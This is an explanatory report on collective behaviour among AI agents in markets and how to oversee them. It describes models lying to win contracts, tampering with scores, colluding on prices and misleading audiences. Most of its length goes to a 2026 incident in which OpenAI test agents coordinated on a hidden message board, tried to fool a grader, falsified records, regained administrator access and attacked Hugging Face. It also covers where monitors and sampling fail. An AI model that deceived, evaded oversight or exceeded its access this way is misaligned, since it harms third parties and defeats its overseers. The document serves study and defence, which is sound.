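With s = 0.5 and 10% selfish farms, an enforcer invests 0.45 units and a selfish farm only 0.10, so the selfish farms die out. With 40% selfish farms, an enforcer invests 0.30 units and a selfish farm 0.40, so the enforcers die out. The outcome changes when selfish farms make up one third of the population, so strict enforcers can defeat a rare deviator but need two thirds of the population to win.

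### What repeated mutation does to strict enforcers

If farms keep changing their principles at random, chance will eventually carry the population across that line in one direction or the other. Chassang calculates how often each side would be in control in a simplified version with N farms, where one farm changes hands at a time and mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions. The enforcers' long-run share is

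(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

With s = 0.5 and N = 10, the term (1 − s)^(N−1) is 0.5⁹, or 1/512, so the enforcers' long-run share is 1/513, about 0.2%. The share is this low because a lone selfish farm has a 2.6% chance of taking over a population of enforcers, while a lone enforcer has only a 0.005% chance of taking over a selfish population. If enforcers gave humans 10% of their beer instead of half, their long-run share would be 28%.

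However, the formula doesn't show how long a takeover would take. With 50 farms and s = 0.5, the enforcers' long-run share is practically zero, yet a lone selfish farm would succeed only about once in 425 million attempts. If deviations came one at a time, strict enforcement could outlast any real market. In the simulation, enforcement failed within 100 rounds, partly because many farms changed their principles at once. Chassang had set high mutation and replacement rates to save money. A slower simulation might therefore end differently instead of just taking longer. In a real market, limiting how many agents change in the same week could matter a great deal.

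### Enforcers that give way when outnumbered

Pragmatic enforcers are designed to survive periods when they are a minority. In Chassang's theoretical version, they behave like selfish farms during those periods and trade with everyone. Once they are a majority, they trade only with each other, and they start sharing with humans when their majority is large enough that sharing never makes them grow more slowly than selfish farms. To give humans half their beer, for example, they must wait until they make up at least two thirds of the population. Chassang proves that when mutations are rare, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. The drawback is that humans get nothing whenever the pragmatic farms are a minority.

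The constitution in the simulation was less extreme. It told farms to give 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% if not. The farms also learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round. If that share was above 40%, they applied all their trading rules. If it was below 40%, they required only that a partner give something.

Humans received about a quarter more beer from pragmatic farms than from norm-enforcing ones, although both kinds completed almost the same share of trades. The pragmatic farms apparently gained by choosing better when to refuse. The statistical evidence is modest, with ten runs of each version and a p-value of about 5%, but the pragmatic constitution also came first with two other models. On Qwen3-8B, farms that started with it gave 34.4% of their beer, compared with 27.1% for norm enforcers. On gpt-5-mini, with one run for each of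 two slightly different ways of replacing principles, they gave 42.1% and 39.9%. Altruistic enforcers came ahead of norm enforcers in one of those runs, so the order of those two is less certain.

Some of the decline in sharing may be due to random revision rather than competition. Each round, a farm had a 25% chance of replacing the contents of one of its ten places, chosen at random, so the sharing principle had a 2.5% chance of being lost. Over 100 rounds, about 92% of farms would lose the original principle this way even if selfish farms had no advantage, although a later revision might restore it. A control with random replacement of farms, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, would have shown how much of the decline was due to selection. The comparison between constitutions is still informative because all four faced the same rate of revision. These random losses are another reason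 to keep an agent's most important commitments where it can't revise them.

The enforcers also need to see each other's constitutions. A real company might publish its agent's principles, but Chassang points out that others would struggle to verify that the agent applies them to every decision, and that checking might expose trade secrets. The enforcers could instead judge agents by their past conduct, which would be harder to fake, but this would bring back the noisy evidence that lets small deviations spread in Ely and Szentes's model. Enforcement would also fail if one firm controlled most of production, because it would have little need for trading partners.

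### Training models to win over an audience

In Chassang's game, selfish farms spread because they could invest more. A model can also become less honest because dishonest messages are more popular. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and told them to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who compared two messages and chose one.

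The researchers used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each person would say about the messages. GPT-4o then checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and events. Each gain in the table is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The other figures show the share of messages with false or misleading claims before and after training.

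| Model and method | Sales: gain | Sales: misleading | Elections: gain | Elections: false | Social media: gain | Social media: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |
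| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The clearest case of a trade-off is Qwen on social media, where false posts nearly tripled as the model became more popular. In one post it changed a bombing's reported death toll from 78 to 80. But Llama became more popular on the same task while posting fewer falsehoods under both methods. The sales results are weak evidence of a trade-off. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, and Llama's larger gain with text feedback came with only about three more misleading pitches in 1,024.

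El and Zou's abstract makes the link between gains and harms look closer than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. Its election figures combine one model's gain with the other model's harms.

They also measured populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour. With these measures included, harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The pattern was less consistent with a second simulated audience, whose members had an age, income and education but no life story. Misleading sales claims and populism again rose, by 18% and 19% on average relative to the untrained models. But false election claims did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%. So training for popularity often makes a model less honest, but how much depends on the model,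 the task and the audience.

The gains in persuasion carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch 56.2% of the time. However, they only read the pitches and never received a product they could check against its description.

### Bidding for contracts and jobs

An agent that rewrites its own instructions can learn from a client's choices even when its model isn't trained on them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its skills, costs and limits, and the client saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and revised its instructions. GPT-4o played the client and also checked the bidders' statements against their private descriptions.

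All six models won more often after the revision. When given no instruction about deception, GPT-5 raised its win rate from 6% to 48% and Qwen3-Max from 8% to 44%. The share of sessions with at least one false statement was already between 84% and 94%, so it had little room to rise. The share of turns containing deception rose for every model, including from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace. Their experiment does not test this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no population of honest and deceptive agents competed over many rounds. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from lying. The agents may have learned to write better bids in other ways, and those given explicit permission to deceive did so more often but did not consistently win more.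 Agents told to reflect on how to win honestly also did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract that way, though about 40% of its turns still contained some deception. Honest strategies were less reliable in new scenarios, where Qwen3-Max won 67% of contracts with an honest strategy and all of them with a deceptive one.

Competition can also lead a model to cheat during training. When Zhang and colleagues told three copies of Llama-3.1-8B that only the most accurate would advance to the next stage, all three tampered with the recorded scores, and the two trailing copies did so more often than the leader.

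A labour market can also reward poor work even when no agent lies. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a freelance platform on which agents could either bid for jobs or spend a round improving a skill. Clients saw an agent's price and reputation but not its skill. Under a flat fee, GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, by bidding low (its average winning bid was 55% of the client's budget) and spending only 2.9% of rounds on training.

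The researchers then changed the rules. When the platform published winning prices, agents undercut each other and the average winning bid fell from 71% to 61% of budget. When pay depended on the quality of the work, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's own scale. Agents also tended to train more, although this effect varied with how the reputation system worked. Skill was just a number in the main experiments, and the study did not measure honesty or harm to others, but it shows that the same models can invest more or less in good work depending on what the market pays for.

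Agents can also learn to collude. Han and colleagues had eight copies of Qwen3-8B choose whether to collude in each of three rounds. Colluders gained 20% if enough others joined them and lost 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. All the agents saw what the others had done. When collusion needed only two or four agents, early successes encouraged the rest and it spread. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged them and it often fell to almost nothing. When four agents were needed, training against collusion at first reduced the rate from 76.8% to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method, but it rose again as agents saw others succeed.

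### What real customers and slower change might alter

In the experiments with the most dishonesty, buyers had no way to discover the truth. El and Zou's audience never used the product, and Ying and colleagues' client chose a bidder without seeing the work. A real customer who receives the wrong item can complain, ask for a refund or go elsewhere. This protection would be weakest for claims that buyers can't easily check even after the purchase.

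Studies suggest that financial pressure does not always make AI sellers more dishonest. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents with falling revenue were not detectably more likely to send misleading or otherwise misaligned messages, but the data are compatible with anything from a large fall in the odds to more than a doubling. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested simulated sellers under pressure from higher fees, a price war or debt. With reputation scores alone, dishonest sales brought in 3% to 4% of profit, whatever the pressure. Adding warrants, a kind of guarantee, almost eliminated deception under higher fees and debt, but was less effective when pressure cut directly into sellers' profit margins.

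The use of small models seriously limits El and Zou's study and the collusion experiment. It is less of a limitation for the other studies, because Ying and colleagues tested GPT-5, and Chassang got similar results from an 8-billion-parameter model and from gpt-6-luna.

The objection that agents in these experiments were replaced too quickly is harder to dismiss. Chassang's economy replaced 40% of its farms every round, and Pilgrim and colleagues' market removed an agent as soon as its money ran out. People do not usually change their shopping agent that often, and may keep a mediocre one for years. But ideas can spread faster than whole agents. Chassang cites a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The agents exchanged attack methods on a shared message board, and later agents adopted an earlier one's mistaken belief about how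 their task would be scored. The official reports do not suggest that these agents made full copies of themselves.

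## Recognising behaviour that appears only in the group

The spread of ideas between agents in the Hugging Face attack is one example of collective behaviour. Agents can also settle on a shared convention, keep prices high without agreeing to, copy each other's mistakes or divide a job among themselves. An overseer who tests agents one at a time can miss all of this, because what each agent does depends on what the others do.

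### Conventions that no single agent prefers

A convention is a choice that pays off mainly because others make the same one, such as driving on the left. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from the same list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five turns, but their instructions didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models, groups still settled on a single letter by round 15. Groups of 200 did so about as quickly.

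Some letters won far more often than others, although all were equally useful. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama-3.1-70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third turn, it chose M 56.3% of the time. Much of the difference came from how agents reacted to two failed matches in a row. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Once M had a small lead, agents had more successful turns with it and kept using it, until the whole group used M.

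A slight initial preference may have helped, since 10,000 trials can't rule out a preference of about one percentage point. This makes little difference to an overseer, because testing agents individually would have found nothing worth reporting.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. After a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. The share of these stubborn agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some groups of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the less favoured letter without any stubborn agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. A convention that nearly every agent follows may therefore be very easy or very hard to change.

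In a marketplace, refund periods or payment methods could take the place of the letters. If separate groups keep settling on the same option although single agents choose evenly, that is a sign of group bias. An overseer could test for this by running 40 small groups in a sandbox. If one of two equal options won in 30 of them, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The groups should have the same mix of models as the real market, because Ashery and colleagues used only one model at a time and the favoured letters differed between models.

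### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose two agents sell the same item, which costs $10 to supply, to 100 buyers a day. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both agents charge $11, each earns $50 a day, and if both charge $15, each earns $250. An agent that cuts its price to $14 earns $400 that day. But if its rival drops to $11 the next day, the first agent can earn at most $50. Compared with both agents staying at $15, it earns $150 more on the first day and at least $200 less on the second.

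Two agents that learn only from their own profits can discover that price cuts are unprofitable. Buyers then pay $4 more per item, although neither agent has sent the other a message. Testing either agent against a seller with a fixed price would not reveal the problem.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three other economists, describes this pattern in simple learning programs that competed in a simulated market and settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually rose back. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, reports that agents running on GPT-4 also kept prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions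 affected how far above.

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since costs may have risen. The evidence is stronger if a test seller undercuts the others and they respond with a sharp price cut, then return together to the old price. Both studies concentrated on markets with two sellers, and the pattern is probably harder to sustain among hundreds, where one of them usually gains by undercutting the rest.

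### Herds, cascades and shared habits

Agents herd when they copy others instead of relying on their own evidence. Suppose shopping agents decide one after another whether to trust a new seller. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier agents decided. The first two follow their own evidence. If they agree, the third does best to copy them even when its own evidence points the other way, and so does every agent after it. If they disagree, the next two start afresh. The chance that the whole herd goes wrong is

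0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 16%

A majority vote among 101 agents that each relied on their own evidence would be wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 votes. When agents follow earlier choices instead, economists call the herd an information cascade. It is a mistake to count a thousand later purchases as a thousand separate recommendations, because they contain no more information than the first two. The agents that took an empty file as proof of an invented contact list made a similar mistake.

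Agents can also act alike without observing each other if they share a habit. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market called *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which around 100 customer agents could deal with 300 businesses. Customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality. Testing one agent can reveal this habit, but its main effect appears only in a market, where sellers have a reason to compete on speed and neglect quality.

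An overseer can tell whether agents are herding or independently choosing the same seller by hiding other agents' purchases from a random sample of agents. If the sampled agents' choices scatter, the rest were herding. If they still choose the same seller, either they share a habit or the seller is better.

### The shared message board of July 2026

The best-documented real case of collective behaviour took place in a test environment at OpenAI. The company was measuring the hacking ability of two models with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a particular program through a particular flaw. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing.

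The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable towards the agents.

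Some ExploitGym tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents left a message in the store asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents soon had a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. However, they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way, so they tried to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days on a problem that didn't exist, and newcomers learned about the supposed grader from agents already on the board. This was the same kind of cascade as the false verdict on a seller, but the agents put far more effort into it.

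The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board suggested looking for Hugging Face login details, because a restricted dataset there might be useful. Another agent found some the next day and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server, and a second agent repeated the method and shared it. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, roughly 60% of messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

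Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR describes one that refused to take part and another that carried on but avoided the most damaging actions. The group could also restrain its members. When one agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to request access, it asked the board for consent, and ethical objections stopped the plan.

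### Roles that nobody assigned in advance

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent started handing out work. Its share of all assignments fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed rules for shared property, such as naming an owner for each item and announcing changes early enough for others to veto them. These rules didn't always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

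Some agents sought out others with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the other agents information. One recruit hesitated because it still had budget left, and another agent urged it on by arguing that the result would save hundreds. In its reasoning, the recruit weighed its own loss against the benefit to the rest and appears to have agreed.

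An agent working alone could not have faced this choice, and METR concludes that the group achieved some results that even a long-running single agent probably could not. The underlying tendencies were easier to see in advance. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended tools during training, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between them rose sharply. Tests of single agents could have shown that they were willing to cheat and cooperate, but not how large a project this would lead to.

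An overseer can recognise divided roles when agents with unrelated tasks begin to work on parts of one job and some act in ways that lower their own scores. Removing the coordinators may not end such a project. All 11 agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early on 12 July, and activity fell. But many other agents stopped at the same time, so the fall may have had little to do with losing the coordinators.

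### How many agents took part

According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Even if only 20,000 agents ran, no more than 6% used the board in that period.

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) gives a lower figure of 533 attackers. In METR's report, 533 is the number of agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. Others arrived later. Leech and Fraser also infer that about 50 agents declined, but an agent that didn't take part may have been busy with something else.

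The two official reports give different times for the start of the board, probably because they date different actions by the same agent. OpenAI puts the first entry at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and METR puts the start of the main board at about 23:00. According to METR, the agent wrote its first message to others about seven hours after discovering that it could leave entries. A smaller board, in a different part of the software store, was in use by about 17:00.

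METR and OpenAI also differ on how many tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate of 30% to 40% from the benchmark's creators, while OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both can be right if models solved some of the impossible tasks by unintended routes. The 198 unsolved tasks matter more here because they include 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so the agents to watch first are those that can't finish their work honestly.

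OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely. Most agents evidently had both aims, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

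### How long it went on

Agents had been leaving each other messages in OpenAI's systems for two months before the attack. Staff saw parts of this several times.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking others for a missing file | Other agents found such notes and added their own |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet | Agents continued to use the board |
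| 27 June | An alert led staff to an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents made the software store unavailable | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents started a new board | They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests |

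The alert that led to the shutdown came 68 days after the first note and 11 days after the new board began. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion sooner. It cut off the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the incident on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible.

So staff had seen signs of the activity in June and July, but they treated these warnings as security faults in one piece of software. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of agents communicating with each other. The software fault was real, but fixing it did not address the agents' habit of working together.

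An overseer could have recognised the pattern from the store. By 19 July, the store, which was meant for software packages, held about 1.2 million entries that agents had written as messages or parts of files. Transcripts were a less reliable source, because some agents had experimented with falsifying the record of their actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small tests, though METR could not rule out better-hidden ones.

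### Ideas that outlasted the agents

The attack grew because the agents passed goals, tools and working methods to one another, not because they multiplied. The blogger baronca, in *AI*, calls this "coordination" rather than "an awakening". On this reading, the agents needed only a place where useful information could persist and spread, not a commander or a shared mind.

METR traced the history of one idea, a mailbox on the board. An agent set up the first one on the evening of 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, set up its own. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within minutes an agent looked at it and copied the design. The copy eventually held 124 entries. Similar behaviour in many agents can therefore come from copying, or from the same model facing the same problem. To tell which, an overseer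 needs to know when each agent first showed the behaviour and what that agent had read beforehand.

OpenAI wiped the agents' message board when it rebuilt the software store on 6 July, but agents had a new one less than a day after the tests restarted. The research model had been in training while the old board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the store.

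Ideas probably spread more easily because the agents were similar. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate. METR noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were instances of similar models doing similar work. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that a sense of belonging to a swarm may also have spread through the board, and cites research in which a conversation partner's assumptions changed how a model described its own identity. One agent reasoned that "we should obey collective", but nobody has tested whether the board caused such thoughts.

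### Whether "swarm" or "society" fits

Leech and Fraser call the group a complex society, with its own dialect, a group identity and a hierarchy based on merit. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that such agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport describes agents more plainly, as programs that prompt a language model in a loop.

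"Swarm" captures how quickly the agents joined in and that nobody had organised them beforehand. It fits less well with the named coordinators, who assigned and tracked work. "Society" suggests lasting institutions and members with different interests, while most of these agents wanted to cheat the same test and stopped within a few days. Lee and colleagues still seem right that no full society of agents exists yet. The group was closer to a temporary workforce that had assembled itself. Newport's description is accurate for each agent, but it leaves out the written record that connected them.

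A repeat would be less likely among agents in a market. They work for different owners, run on different models and often gain at each other's expense, so they have less reason to share discoveries or sacrifice their own task. Commercial agents also have protections that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

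Agents in a market can leave messages in many places, such as reviews, product listings and public code. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that making models well behaved one at a time is not enough, because safety will also depend on the world they share. An overseer can start by listing the places where one agent can write and another can read. A warning sign would be the same phrase, script or goal appearing in agents with unrelated tasks soon after one of them posts it.

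### How much of Moltbook came from people

Moltbook, the social network for agents, looks like a natural place to observe collective behaviour outside a laboratory. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined and wrote doctrines for it. Another proposed replacing English with a language built on 256 basic symbols, and others suggested improvements. In a thread about destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan and called this hypothetical analysis.

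Wang and colleagues interpret these episodes as signs of a closed society drifting away from human values, but several have simpler explanations. In one, a single account answered a call for AIs to go on strike by repeating a compliment about software architecture, as a badly written spam program might. In another, which Wang and colleagues class as a collusion attack, an agent posted what appeared to be a secret access key, and the replies gave sound advice, warning others not to use the key and recommending that it be replaced.

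Moltbook was not closed either, because owners could tell their agents what to post. In early 2026, the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that people could post while posing as agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents tend to post at regular intervals unless their owners prompt them. Li could not trace any of the viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent, although some of the accounts had posted too little to classify.

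Agents may still have written some of what appeared on Moltbook. A person may have started Crustafarianism and agents may then have spread it without further help, and that would still be collective behaviour. But the number of agents taking part is a poor measure of how widely an idea has spread, since a thousand accounts with one owner may reflect one person's decision. An overseer should trace a trend to its earliest posts and group the accounts by owner before concluding that agents came up with it.

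### Why an isolated population may lose its safety

Wang and colleagues also argue that a population of agents that keeps modifying itself without outside correction cannot stay as safe as it was at the start. They call this impossible in their abstract, but their proof supports only the weaker conclusion that safety will typically decline.

Their model treats ideal conduct as a probability distribution π* over everything the agents could write, with nearly all of its weight on acceptable text. The population's actual distribution in round t is Pₜ. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

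D(π* ‖ Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / Pₜ(z)]

The sum covers every possible text z. It is zero if the agents behave ideally, and grows if they almost never write something they should, such as a particular kind of refusal. In each round, the agents produce N texts, possibly filter them by their own criteria, and all retrain on what remains. Isolation means that the next state depends only on the present one, with no new information about π*.

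The first step of the argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. The agents' information about human standards therefore cannot increase. But it could stay the same, so this step alone does not show that safety declines.

The second step concerns safe behaviour that has become rare. A response that appears on average once in 2,000 texts has a 61% chance of being missing from a round of 1,000. Wang and colleagues then assume that if neither the response nor anything similar appears, retraining reduces its probability by at least a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small error. Each absence therefore makes the next more likely. If the fraction is 10%, the response's probability falls from 0.05% to 0.045%, and the chance that it is missing from the next round rises to 64%.

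The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. It is plausible for models that train on their own output, but training on one thing can strengthen a related habit that is missing from the data. The decline begins only once some safe behaviour has become rare. Because every agent in the model retrains in every round, the result does not apply to a population that keeps an unchanged agent to check the others.

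Wang and colleagues tested two systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, the agents retrained on questions they had set themselves, and in the other they stored summaries of their conversations. The researchers used a known attack to try to extract answers to 50 harmful requests, and checked truthfulness with 817 questions. Both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. In the first, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The second resisted attack better but lost truthfulness faster, perhaps because the summaries repeated and reinforced errors. The researchers did not run the same systems with outside correction, so the results don't show whether isolation caused the decline.

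A marketplace is not isolated in this sense, since customers complain and owners correct their agents. But the argument still applies unless that feedback contains information about safety. Customers who give high ratings for unnecessary refunds also provide outside feedback, but their ratings reward the wrong behaviour.

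## Monitoring more agents than people can watch

In a large market, an overseer has to find safety drift, fraud and collective behaviour among far more activity than people can read. The work has five steps: choosing what to measure, collecting the data, sorting it with automated monitors, sending a share to people for review, and checking that the monitors and the people catch what they should. Each step misses some of the harm that reaches it, so the whole process catches a smaller share than any single step does.

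### What to measure and when to look

Real-time monitoring suits clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sharing private data. Chan and colleagues point out that it doesn't require anyone to keep records, just as a filter can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation. It can also hold a payment until the owner confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. But it finds only what a program can recognise immediately. Bias in a hiring agent may take months to show, and a price rise may be suspicious only because other sellers raised their prices at the same time. For these harms the overseer needs stored records, sometimes even after the agent has stopped running, since its owner may start another with the same memory and goal.

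The records also have to show which customers are agents. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. Agents that pay in other ways may not be identified, so a count based on these records could be too low.

### One harmful transaction in 100,000

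Suppose a marketplace handles 10 million transactions a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. An automated monitor that catches 95% of the harmful transactions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones each day. If one person can review 100 alarms a day, the marketplace needs about 500 reviewers.

The share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

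where π is the share of transactions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful ones that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Here the result is 0.19%, or about one alarm in 527. A reviewer would see a real case roughly once every five working days.

Raising the monitor's sensitivity, s, from 95% to 99% would barely help, because it would add four true alarms a day and leave all 50,000 false ones. If the false-alarm rate, f, were halved, 250 fewer reviewers would be needed.

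A second filter that examines only what the first monitor flagged can cut the false alarms much further. If it keeps 90% of the harmful transactions and 2% of the harmless ones, about 86 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, few enough for 11 people to review. However, nine more harmful transactions then go unreviewed.

These savings depend on the two filters making unrelated mistakes, but different monitors will often flag the same unusual but harmless orders. The last row of the table shows the effect of the second filter repeating a fifth of the first one's false alarms.

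| Monitoring | Harmful transactions sent to people | False alarms sent to people | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 | 50,000 | 501 |
| With a second filter whose errors are unrelated | 86 | 1,000 | 11 |
| With a second filter that repeats a fifth of the false alarms | 86 | 10,000 | 101 |

The second filter should therefore use different information. If the first reads the order, the second might check whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer complained.

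Reviewers get worse at this work as their load grows. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who come to trust the automated verdict, or who approve requests by reflex after seeing too many. They recommend a fixed limit on each reviewer's load. When the queue exceeds it, the platform should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Early signs of trouble include a longer queue, less time on each case and reviewers overruling the monitor less often. Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

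### Testing the monitors and the reviewers

The 95% catch rate in this example is an assumption, and a real overseer could not confirm it by random checks. The monitor misses five harmful transactions a day among the roughly 9.95 million it does not flag. If 100 extra people together read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged transactions a day, they would find one missed case about every 200 days.

Planting known harmful cases works much better. If an overseer hides 50 of them among the alarms and reviewers catch 40, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. A rate of 80% would mean that the monitor, the second filter and the reviewers together catch about 68 of the 100 harmful transactions (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8). Reid and colleagues also suggest using old cases. Experts judge these with plenty of time, and the overseer then compares the experts' verdicts with what reviewers catch under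 a normal load.

Planted cases can also reveal a monitor that has stopped working. According to a commentary on Anthropic's latest safety report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that sorts harmful content from harmless. If an overseer planted 20 cases a day in every category a classifier should cover, a complete failure in any category would be obvious within a day.

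But these tests only measure whether a monitor catches harms that somebody has thought of. A monitor could catch every planted case of false advertising and still miss a new kind of fraud.

### Why a random sample misses coordination

An overseer can also pick agents at random and examine everything about them, including their memory. This works well for finding faults in individual agents. If 5% of agents hold an unsafe script, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them.

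Sampling individual agents can miss coordination between them. A random sample of 1% of agents includes both parties to only 1 in 10,000 exchanges (0.01 × 0.01). It includes at least one party to about 2% of exchanges, but one party's records may look ordinary on their own.

Suppose 20 agents in a market of 100,000 are secretly fixing prices, and each pair of them exchanges one message a day, for a total of 190 messages a day. The overseer could sample individual agents, exchanges between them, or groups of agents that deal with each other unusually often.

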